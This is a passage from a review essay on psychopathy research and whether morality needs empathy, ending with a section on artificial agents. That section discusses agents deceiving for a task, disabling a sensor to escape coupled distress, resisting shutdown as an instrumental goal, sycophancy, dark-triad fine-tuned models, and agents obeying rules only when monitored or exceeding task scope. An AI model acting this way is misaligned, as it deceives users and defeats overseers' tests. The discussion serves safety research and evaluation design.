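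The small differences in judgment are compatible with empathy being very important. Campos and colleagues found a gap in affective empathy that corresponds to a correlation of about −0.20 with psychopathy. Suppose empathy strongly affects how well people reason about morality, so that the two correlate at 0.5. Reduced empathy alone would then produce a correlation of −0.20 × 0.5 = −0.10 between psychopathy and the quality of moral reasoning, which is the size of the deficit Marshall and colleagues found. But that deficit was not statistically significant, so it is also compatible with empathy having no effect.

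In *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Larsen (2020) recommends giving up all-or-nothing theories. He argues that many researchers have assumed that psychopaths have no emotions, and so predicted that psychopaths can't make moral judgments at all. Studies have not supported this prediction, so he proposes that somewhat weaker emotions cause somewhat different judgments. His proposal fits the evidence better, but it is hard to refute because he doesn't specify how large the difference should be.

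### Nichols against rationalism

The philosopher Shaun Nichols put forward a well-known version of the sentimentalist argument in 2002. According to Wonderly's survey of the debate, *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Nichols traces core moral judgments to knowledge of rules against harming others and an emotional mechanism triggered by other people's suffering. The rules behind these judgments forbid acts, such as hitting, that would upset us even without a rule. A school may also forbid wearing pajamas, but that wouldn't upset us if there were no rule against it. Someone who knew both rules but didn't find hitting upsetting might see no important difference between them.

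Nichols relied on the moral/conventional task, which young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities pass but the psychopathic men in Blair's study failed. If moral judgment depended mainly on reasoning, the men should have done better than the children. Nichols only has to assume that the men reason better than a four-year-old.

The argument against rationalism fails if psychopathic people can pass the task, and the larger study of 109 prisoners suggests that many can. Callous prisoners did slightly worse, as Nichols would expect, but that is a much weaker objection to rationalism than if they had failed a task that nearly every child can pass.

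### Whether psychopathic people's reason is intact

Heidi Maibom rejects the premise about reason, arguing in *Moral unreason* (Maibom, 2005) that psychopathic people's practical reason is impaired and that rationalists can therefore explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. Practical reason is the ability to work out what to do and then do it, which an IQ test hardly measures. Wonderly recounts a case from Robert Hare in which a man on his way to a party wanted to buy beer but had forgotten his wallet. Instead of walking home to get it, he chose an absurdly risky means to his end, robbing a gas station and seriously injuring the attendant.

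Maibom points out that psychopathic people are impulsive, overestimate their abilities and have trouble changing course when things go wrong. She thinks these weaknesses also make it harder for them to apply Kant's test, which is to ask whether you could want everyone to act on your principle. Suppose Anna wants Ben to take the blame for her mistake. To apply the test, she would have to set aside her wish to look good, think of her plan as a general policy and imagine an office where everyone followed it. Someone who thinks only about his immediate goal may never take these steps.

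Other philosophers doubt that these weaknesses amount to irrationality. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti, whose work Wonderly summarizes, argue that psychopathic people sometimes miss relevant information but can still pursue their ends sensibly with the information they have. In the card game, psychopathic prisoners stopped about as early as others when there was a five-second pause, which fits this reading. Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues that calling such people irrational is either factually wrong or conceptually problematic.

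Maibom's explanation also seems to apply to too many people. Many impulsive people plan badly and still feel terrible when they hurt someone. As Wonderly notes, psychopathic people's moral failings seem much worse than their general failings of reason, and anyone who attributes the moral failings to poor reasoning has to explain this difference.

Another defense of rationalism denies that reason and feeling are separate. Maibom argues that if a lack of fear keeps a child from learning through punishment, the child has lost a rational ability, because learning from consequences is part of reason. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, draws on work by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues to argue that responding to reasons itself involves feeling. He considers this a better defense than tracing psychopaths' behavior mainly to poor reasoning. It protects rationalism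 from the evidence about psychopathy, but that evidence could then no longer help decide between rationalism and the opposing view, because both would expect a person without certain feelings to respond badly to moral reasons.

### Kennett and concern for reasons

*Autism, empathy and moral agency* (Kennett, 2002) compares psychopathy with autism. Kennett starts from the common claims that psychopathic and autistic people both lack empathy. But autistic people don't seem to share the psychopath's indifference to morality, so a lack of empathy can't explain that indifference. She concludes that the moral thinking of autistic people supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's.

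Kennett thinks psychopathic people lack "reverence for reason", a concern to act in accordance with reason that she regards as the core moral motive. According to Wonderly, Kennett sees signs of this lack in how they handle their own lives. A psychopathic man may decide in the morning to become a professional athlete and by evening to become a doctor, without training for either. He rarely asks whether a desire is a good reason to do something, and when he does, it rarely changes what he does.

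Kennett's comparison fails if autistic people have the relevant kind of empathy. Most of them apparently do, so their moral concern may come from the feelings that Hume's followers consider essential. To support Kennett's larger claim, researchers would need to find people who feel little concern for others but do what is right because they think they have good reason to. They might find them among autistic people with severe alexithymia, although alexithymia seems to make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

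Kennett's position allows feeling a role in moral reasoning. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (Kennett, 2006), she argues that rationalism is compatible with the evidence from psychopathy. She also points out that Kant considered moral feeling necessary for being receptive to reason. Her disagreement with sentimentalists is therefore partly about whether the feeling that matters is respect for reasons or sympathy for people.

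### Prinz and the other emotions

Jesse Prinz is a sentimentalist who thinks morality doesn't need empathy. In *Against Empathy* (Prinz, 2011), he defines empathy as feeling an emotion that we take another person to have. He argues that moral judgments consist of other emotions, such as anger, disgust, guilt and admiration.

Suppose Anna sees someone pick a stranger's pocket on a train. She is angry at the thief, but she can't be sharing the victim's anger, because he hasn't noticed the theft. Prinz also points out that people condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone's suffering, and that someone who is robbed feels outrage without empathizing with himself. These examples show convincingly that an adult's moral judgment doesn't have to include a shared feeling or follow from one on each occasion.

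They don't show that morality could do without empathic concern. Anna may be angry because she cares what happens to the stranger, whether or not she shares his feelings. Prinz discusses concern separately and thinks it somewhat more useful than empathy, though still of limited use. This matters for psychopathy because reduced concern is one of the clearer findings about psychopathic people, at least in their self-reports.

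Prinz also argues that children can learn morality without empathy. A child who hits someone may be frightened when an adult shouts at her, sad when she loses a privilege and ashamed when others shut her out. She also copies adults' outrage. According to Prinz, psychopathic people fail to learn morality this way mainly because they feel too little fear and sadness.

Two findings make this less convincing. Psychopathic prisoners learned as well as others when a task involved only punishment. Adults also scold children for wearing pajamas to school, yet most four-year-olds see hitting as a different kind of wrong. Prinz could reply that adults get angry about hitting but are merely annoyed about pajamas. But adults often also point out the crying victim, so it would be hard to rule out that empathy helps children learn the difference. Passos-Ferreira's *In defense of empathy* also challenges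 Prinz on moral development. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) raises a different objection, that moral competence involves more than moral judgment, so empathy could be needed for another part of it.

Prinz's positive view, that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, has its own difficulties. Larsen describes a thought experiment in which Prinz imagines Mary, who grew up alone and without moral feelings but has read the great moral philosophers and learned all their principles. Prinz thinks she doesn't truly believe that killing is wrong until the thought of it disturbs her. But a rationalist would say that Mary already believes it, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with Prinz.

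Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, finds no compelling evidence that emotions are necessary or sufficient for moral judgment. Even if they were both, he argues, this would not be good support for the claim that moral judgments consist of emotions, because two things can occur together in every case without being the same thing. For example, every animal with a heart might also have kidneys without hearts being made of kidneys.

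### Judgments that don't motivate

Suppose Anna tells a friend, "It would be wrong to let Ben take the blame," but feels no motivation to own up. Philosophers disagree about whether she has made a moral judgment.

*Motivational internalists* hold that moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it. If Anna sincerely judged that she ought to own up, she would feel at least slightly moved to do so. Since she doesn't, they conclude that she used "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call wrong. The philosopher Michael Smith defends a weaker version, in which a person who makes a moral judgment is either motivated to act on it or irrational. *Externalists* think Anna can sincerely judge that she ought to own up and not care, which would make her an amoralist.

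What a test of moral judgment can show depends on which side of this dispute is right. Suppose researchers found people who have no empathy, give normal answers to every moral question and are never moved by their own answers. An externalist could conclude that moral judgment doesn't need empathy. A stricter internalist would conclude that these people had learned to predict what others call wrong, and that the test had not measured moral judgment. More data of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

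Prinz and Nichols both think feeling is central to morality, but they interpret the evidence from psychopathy differently. According to Wonderly, Prinz thinks it supports internalism, because psychopaths seem to lack both moral competence and moral motivation. Nichols thinks it counts against some forms of internalism.

Both sides need a way to recognize moral judgments that doesn't already assume whether morality needs empathy. Wonderly describes proposals to use the moral/conventional task or a person's skill with moral concepts. Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that psychopathic people do badly on both. In one case, a man described raping and murdering a woman, then advised his interviewer that caring and compassion were the secret to a good relationship. Adina Roskies replies that psychopathic people's moral concepts may be impaired but are still moral concepts. Her reply is reasonable,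 because people can have a concept without understanding it well. For example, a child who thinks whales are fish still has some concept of a whale.

One useful test would be whether people can disagree with their society about what is wrong. Someone who uses "wrong" only to mean "what others call wrong" could not sincerely say that everyone else is mistaken. The online study asked some people for their own standards and others for society's, and psychopathic traits were related to both sets of answers. This is weak evidence that people with these traits have moral views of their own, although the participants were not prisoners with severe psychopathy.

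The evidence about conduct is also less damaging to internalism than it may seem, because internalists require only that people who make moral judgments have some motivation to act on them. A man who robs someone he knows he shouldn't rob may feel slightly reluctant but want the money more, so he isn't necessarily an amoralist. To refute internalism, researchers would need to find people who sincerely make moral judgments and have no moral motivation at all. People with strong psychopathic traits don't clearly fit that description, since they still tend to say that being moral is fairly important to them.

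Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may be a better example. According to Wonderly, Roskies argued in 2003 that some of these patients kept their moral beliefs but were no longer inclined to act on them. If so, a person can judge that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. However, patients injured as adults generally don't steal or attack others, so their moral motivation may be weakened rather than gone.

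### Doubts about psychopathy as evidence

Some researchers think philosophers should stop using psychopathy to settle such questions. Marshall and colleagues found no strong evidence that psychopaths have a profound moral deficit. Larsen reports that two reviews reached similar conclusions, one by Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in 2013 and one he wrote with Jalava and Griffiths in 2020. According to Wonderly, Sinnott-Armstrong later called the evidence on psychopaths' moral judgment inconclusive because many studies have methodological problems and their results conflict.

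This is a serious problem for philosophers who treat the deficit as established. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces the idea to Benjamin Rush, who in the 18th century described people who couldn't tell right from wrong but had no other cognitive problem. Cleckley later compared psychopathy to colorblindness. Sackris lists many recent authors who rely on some version of this idea, including Smith, Prinz and Jonathan Haidt.

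Sackris also argues that such a deficit is almost impossible. He thinks people judge moral questions with the same general capacity they use for other topics, so an injury or disorder can't disable moral judgment and leave all other judgment intact. He supports this with brain research, which has linked psychopathy to many different regions. Two meta-analyses of brain scans, for example, used many of the same studies but disagreed about whether psychopathic people have reduced activity in the amygdala.

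The argument works against anyone who thinks psychopathic people have a broken moral faculty. It works less well against sentimentalists, because a general capacity can fail on one topic if it lacks the right information. A wine critic who loses her sense of smell will judge wine badly, even if she judges everything else well. Similarly, someone who feels nothing when others suffer might judge harm badly even if his general capacity for judgment is intact.

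A bigger obstacle is that people can reach the PCL-R cut-off for psychopathy with or without a lack of empathy. If a group diagnosed this way does badly on a moral task, the result doesn't show whether low empathy, impulsiveness or something else was responsible. If the group does well, the members with the least empathy may still have done badly.

Philosophers can avoid part of this problem by looking at narrower traits. Callousness is more relevant than a total psychopathy score to whether morality needs empathy, so studies that separate it from impulsiveness are more useful. But measures of callousness agree poorly with one another, and a person can be callous in some relationships and affectionate in others.

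### What is left of the claim

The claim that every moral judgment requires empathy is almost certainly false. People condemn tax evasion without sharing anyone's distress, and adults with brain damage who have lost much of their guilt and compassion still reject obvious wrongs. It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that feeling for others affects how much weight people give to harm. Weaker feeling for others may explain why people with psychopathic traits tend to find wrongs less serious, though most of the evidence comes from questionnaires and can't establish the cause.

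Empathy, and particularly concern for others, seems to matter more for *moral motivation*. People with psychopathic traits tend to share less money when the recipient can't refuse the split, so they probably have a weaker motive to be fair for its own sake. But concern may not be the only such motive. Someone who felt little for Ben might still own up out of guilt, or because she thought he had a right to the truth. It is still reasonable to claim that concern is an important source of moral motivation and that people with less of it are more likely to need another reason to behave well. No one knows whether a person could be reliably moral with no concern for others, because researchers have not identified people who clearly have none.

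The claim that morality needs empathy is most plausible as a claim about moral development. People injured in early childhood seem to suffer greater moral damage than people injured as adults, but they may have lacked something other than empathy. Adolescents with callous-unemotional traits have good moral knowledge, but this doesn't show that moral development can do without empathy, since some of them may have felt more for others when they were younger. It therefore remains possible that a child who had never been troubled by another person's distress would learn that hitting is forbidden but not understand what is wrong with it.

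## What the human findings can tell the designers of artificial agents

Engineers can now build systems that make plans, follow rules and discuss ethics fluently, but nobody has good evidence that they feel anything. Journalists often compare these systems to psychopaths. If the comparison holds, designers could use research on psychopathic people to anticipate harmful things such systems might do. But a machine may lack empathy for different reasons than a person does, and with different consequences.

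### The comparison with psychopaths

Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, finds two real similarities between artificial agents and psychopaths. Both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and both are instrumentally rational, which means they choose suitable means to their ends. The agents she discusses are designed to achieve an assigned goal as well as possible. If the goal is to win at chess, blackmailing the opponent might be the most effective way to achieve it.

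She also lists differences between psychopathic people and AI systems. Psychopathic people are conscious, feel pleasure and pain, and can reconsider their goals. There is not enough evidence that any AI system is conscious, and engineers call an agent autonomous even if it only chooses the steps toward a goal that someone else set. Psychopathic people could also in principle feel guilt, which is impossible for a machine that can't feel anything.

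Nerantzi compares machines only with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive. She likens both to *homo economicus*, the perfectly selfish calculator of economic theory. Researchers have had trouble finding psychopaths like this, though they may exist, because even people who score high on Machiavellianism questionnaires tend to be impulsive. Nerantzi also relies on Blair's small studies to claim that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from broken conventions, which the larger study of 109 prisoners put in doubt. She therefore mostly compares machines with an idealized psychopath, and findings about real psychopaths may not apply to machines.

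Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that we know murder is wrong because we know what suffering feels like, and that this knowledge requires a central nervous system, which nobody can manufacture. In his view, a machine that expresses sympathy would be faking it, as a psychopath does, and would stop being kind as soon as a calculation favored something else.

Adults who lost much of their guilt and compassion through brain damage still reject obvious wrongs. Stewart could reply that they learned right from wrong before the injury. That may be true, but it would only show how humans learn. He would need a separate argument to show that no other kind of agent could learn right from wrong in another way.

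### Giving machines something to lose

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) propose giving machines a form of vulnerability and affective empathy. They worry that developers mostly work on cognitive empathy. A system that can predict when people are most vulnerable, but has no reason to care, could use its predictions to manipulate them.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote the paper, had already outlined with Kingson Man how to make a machine vulnerable. As Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, engineers would give it internal variables that represent its "health" and program it to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance. Damasio says an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself."

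Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested a simple version of this idea. They trained simulated agents to maintain their own well-being in three small virtual environments. Some agents could observe their partner's internal state, which stood in for cognitive empathy. For others, the partner's distress directly affected their own state, which stood in for affective empathy. The agents helped each other only when their partner's distress affected them directly.

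A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose helping costs an agent *c* units of well-being and relieves its partner of *b* units of distress, and that a share *w* of the partner's distress carries over to the agent. Helping then pays if

*wb* > *c*.

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, the agent helps when *w* is above 0.2. An agent that only observes its partner has a *w* of zero, so it gains nothing by helping unless the partner can return the favor. The result therefore follows largely from how the researchers set up the agents' goals. It still clearly shows that information about suffering is not a motive to relieve it, but not that the motive has to be a shared feeling.

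In a later version, described in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), agents learned to infer their partner's internal state from its outward signs of emotion by assuming that the partner expressed its states roughly as they expressed their own. That assumption would often be wrong if the agent were a machine and its partner a person. An agent that relies on outward signs might also find it easier to change the signs than to relieve the distress.

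Coupling has another weakness, also seen in people. If Ben's crying upsets Anna so much that she leaves the room, she relieves her own distress but not his. An agent that suffers when its partner suffers could likewise benefit from turning off whatever sensor it uses to monitor its partner.

The proposal could also make a machine more like a psychopath. A machine with no stake in its own survival has no selfish reason to hurt anyone. Designers who give it that stake add self-interest, and then depend on the coupling to keep it in check. If the coupling is too weak or breaks down, they have built an agent that looks after itself and doesn't care about others.

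If the vulnerability involved real feeling, the machine might suffer. *Artificial consciousness*, a review, describes a robot with a model of a pain-related nervous system. Its designer hoped this would let the robot catch others' emotions. The review also reports a call to suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050 because conscious machines might suffer. Others have discussed whether a machine could be conscious without suffering, as in some meditative states.

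### Concern and principle without shared feeling

A designer who wants an agent to help others doesn't have to make it share their distress. In the calculation above, *w* could be the weight the designer gives to the partner's welfare in the agent's goal. This would resemble empathic concern. It would also keep the agent from looking away, provided that its goal was the partner's actual welfare rather than a sensor reading.

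Another option is to build in principles, which can cover cases that nobody foresaw. A Scientific American article describes what its writers believed was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. The article argues that programmers can't anticipate every decision a robot will face, and that forbidding every action that might raise an ethical concern would prevent robots from doing much good.

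The debate over whether psychopaths are responsible for their crimes offers some support for this approach. Nerantzi describes philosophers who think psychopaths are responsible because they can reason about what to do. Some of them argue that empathy is only one path to deep moral understanding. Some legal scholars also think that whether someone obeys a norm from self-interest or from sympathy for victims should not matter to criminal law. If these views are right, an agent's lack of moral emotions doesn't by itself show that it can't follow moral norms.

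Shared feeling can also mislead. *Why care resists coding*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, mentions the risk of projecting one's own feelings onto others. A nurse who dreads surgery might assume that her patient does too, when he mainly worries about who will feed his dog. But the paper also warns that simulated empathy imitates the outward signs of care without the sensitivity to vulnerability and the accountability that care requires, and it doesn't recommend doing without feeling.

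An agent guided by concern or principle without feeling is conceivable, but that does not mean anyone knows how to build a reliable one. Welfare is hard to define, and an agent may follow the wording of a principle in a way that the people who wrote it would have hated.

### Which traits carry over

A lack of empathy doesn't by itself explain a robbery, because the robber also has to want the money. Psychopathic people have ordinary desires, and many are impulsive and respond unusually to punishment. A machine may have none of these traits, so we can't assume it will behave like a psychopath just because it feels nothing.

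Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* why a chatbot may have no lasting self-interest. The companion apps they discuss are based on large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing. The model computes each reply anew from the conversation so far and any stored notes about the user. It doesn't wait for or miss the user between messages. If the app sends a good-morning greeting, a timer has triggered the model to write it.

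This is good evidence against a human kind of selfishness but not against harmful behavior. An agent given a set of tools and a goal that takes many steps could deceive someone along the way because deception helps with the task, even if it wants nothing for itself.

Language models can also pick up psychopathic behavior by imitation. In novels, news reports and court records, callous people often lie, boast and threaten. A model trained to sound callous may start doing the same because it learned the association from such text, rather than because it lacks feeling. This may partly explain *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model produce hostile answers on unrelated subjects.

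The human evidence also comes mostly from people with somewhat less empathy than average. If machines feel nothing at all, they are far outside the range that psychologists have studied. We can't infer from a correlation among people what happens when there is no empathy, let alone in a system with no childhood, body or desires.

### Models trained on dark-triad questionnaires

Roshni Lulla, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, studies how easily language models take on dark triad traits. She told Crable that a little prompting was enough, and that the models often became darker than she had asked for. Prompting them to be very kind had much less effect and left them "kind of neutral."

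Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, retrained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta using questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Each training example paired a question about how the model would respond to a statement with the answer that would give the highest score for the trait, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree." The Machiavellian version was trained on only 36 statements. Every model had eight versions, one for each of the three traits, one that combined them, and an opposite of each of these four, for a total of 56.

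The researchers then tested each version five times on material that was not in the training examples, including a short dark triad questionnaire, an empathy questionnaire and two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, a utilitarian would accept a harmful act because of its benefits. In the other, both utilitarians and people who follow moral rules would reject the act. In a deception task, the model could send another player a false message that raised its own payoff and lowered the other player's.

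| Measure | Original models | Machiavellian training | Psychopathic training | Narcissistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.96 | 3.81 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.58 | 3.36 |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.84 | 4.16 |
| Affective dissonance scale (1 to 5; low scores mean more pleasure in others' pain) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
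| Harmful acts accepted when utilitarians would accept them | 50% | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Harmful acts accepted when both views reject them | 22% | 54% | 50% | 40% |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.62 |

Training on a few dozen questionnaire answers clearly changed how the models answered other questions. The models also accepted far more harm that utilitarians would reject, so they had not simply become utilitarians. This resembles the finding that people with psychopathic traits give less weight to norms, not more weight to consequences.

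The training did not produce distinct personalities, however. The models with Machiavellian training scored higher on psychopathy than the models with psychopathic training. Human questionnaires for the two traits overlap heavily, so this result may show only that the training material overlapped in the same way.

A tendency to say yes could explain much of the change on the dilemmas. Suppose the Machiavellian training made the models accept 41% of acts regardless of what they involved and left their other answers unchanged. They would then accept 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.22 = 54% of the acts that both views reject and 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.50 = 70% of the others, almost exactly as they did. But the researchers had balanced agreement and disagreement in the training examples to avoid such a bias, and the bias would have produced about 1.8 selfish lies instead of 1.43. It may therefore explain only part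 of the change. The researchers could test this by rewording the dilemmas so that "no" means accepting the harm.

Lulla and colleagues also acknowledge that the retrained models became worse at following instructions because they had adapted too closely to the short answers in the training material. Some of their odd answers may come from this damage rather than from a coherent dark personality.

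The claim that the models mirror human behavior is weaker still. The researchers gave the same tests, along with several games, to 318 people online. The best predictors of psychopathy in people were age, gender and the two affective empathy scales, not the dilemmas or the deception task. Lying was among the predictors of narcissism, but that statistical model's predictions for new people were, on average, slightly worse than guessing the mean score. The data therefore provide no firm human pattern of lying for the narcissistic models to match.

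### Whether a questionnaire can measure a model

The original models averaged 4.53 out of 5 on the scale for compassion and sympathy, probably because they have learned to answer as a compassionate person would. If the questionnaire were valid for them, ordinary language models would be deeply compassionate, and it would make no sense to compare them to psychopaths. A low score after retraining also doesn't prove that a model has lost compassion.

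These high scores may also explain why Lulla's kind prompts had so little effect. A model that already gives the most sympathetic answer to almost every question has little room to score higher on the questionnaire.

Lulla and colleagues point out that the short dark triad questionnaire shares no statements with the training material. This rules out simple memorization, but the two sets of questions have similar meanings. A model trained to agree that lying is useful will probably also agree when the idea is worded differently. The dilemmas and the deception task are better evidence, though the models only had to choose answers, and their choices affected no one.

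Psychologists trust a questionnaire when its scores predict something beyond the answers themselves, such as how people treat their colleagues. Researchers would have to check separately whether the scores are predictive for models. They could give a questionnaire to many different models, let each work on long tasks with opportunities to cheat, and see whether the models that score high on dark traits cheat more often. Without such evidence, the score describes only how a model answers questionnaires.

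### Intelligence and goals

The *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong defended, holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. This contradicts some people's hope that machines will become moral as they become more intelligent. Armstrong compares that hope to expecting a chess computer to start feeding the hungry once it plays well enough.

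The thesis matters for safety because very different goals can call for the same intermediate steps. Whether an agent's goal is to cure a disease or to make paperclips, the agent will do better if it has more resources and nobody turns it off. An intelligent agent with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore come into conflict with people.

Philosophers who think morality is a matter of reason have grounds to disagree. If there are moral facts, a more intelligent agent should be better at discovering them. Motivational internalists believe that recognizing a moral reason necessarily motivates a rational agent, and if they are right, the agent would act on what it discovered. Both steps are controversial. An agent might discover what morality requires but treat it as just another fact about human beings, without being motivated to act on it.

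The near-zero correlation between psychopathy and intelligence fits the orthogonality thesis, since people who reason well are about as likely as others to be callous. But it can't prove the thesis for machines. People share most of their biology and grow up depending on others, so even the most intelligent person is like the rest of us in many ways. A much greater difference in intelligence might change an agent's goals, or machines might lack the decency that most intelligent people have.

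The thesis is also about what is possible, so a correlation can't refute it either. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite evidence that more capable language models agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mainly to companies' efforts to train the models to behave acceptably. A capable model without that training need not show the same agreement.

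### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Myers and Everett studied whether ordinary people expect intelligent machines to be moral. They report nine studies with a total of 3,895 British participants. In one, 739 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read first that Tom or OmegaAI had very low intelligence, and then that a breakthrough had raised it to an extremely high level. This increased ratings of Tom's morality by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

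Participants might only have meant, reasonably, that an intelligent machine would know more about morality. Later studies therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral understanding and moral motivation. In a study of 362 people, the increase in intelligence raised ratings of moral understanding by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. It also raised ratings of moral motivation, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

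In the last study, the researchers asked 365 people directly what the breakthrough would change. The participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI more motivated to be moral and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous. They may think that an intelligent machine would mean well but could still do a great deal of damage.

The studies' description of OmegaAI may exaggerate the effect. A machine of very low intelligence hardly seems capable of motives, so its first ratings were bound to be low. Participants also knew almost nothing else about it, whereas in real life they might know which company had built it or what it had done to other users. Even so, the results are a warning that people may infer good intentions from good performance. Many people make the opposite mistake about psychopaths, assuming that someone so cold must be unusually clever.

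### Testing conduct

Psychopathic people can usually tell which acts are wrong, yet they harm others more often than most people do. Designers should therefore treat a good score on a moral judgment test as weak evidence that an agent will behave well. Such a test can reveal that a system doesn't know a norm, but a system that passes may still break the norm when doing so would help with a task.

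The score may be even less informative for language models than for people. Fabes and colleagues describe research in which five widely used assistants tended to agree with users' beliefs even when those beliefs were wrong. Their training relied on human ratings, and the raters sometimes preferred an agreeable answer to an accurate one. Someone who asks such a model a moral question may learn mainly which answer people like to hear. The original models in Lulla's study gave very compassionate answers on the questionnaire but chose the selfish lie in about a third of the trials.

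Economic games suggest a better test. A few psychopathic prisoners made fair offers when the other player could reject them and much smaller ones when he couldn't. Researchers can likewise give an agent the same task twice, once with a monitor that would catch a violation and once with no apparent monitor. An agent that follows the rules only when a violation is likely to be caught would pass any test it recognized as a test.

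Researchers can also check whether an agent stays within its task. Suppose a company asks an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own network, and in 30 of 100 simulated runs the agent also breaks into a supplier's network.

Testing easily finds violations that common but often misses rare ones. If an agent breaks the rules in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs will find no violations about 90% of the time. Even 300 runs without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. An agent that performs a million tasks a day could still break the rules in nearly 10,000 of them.
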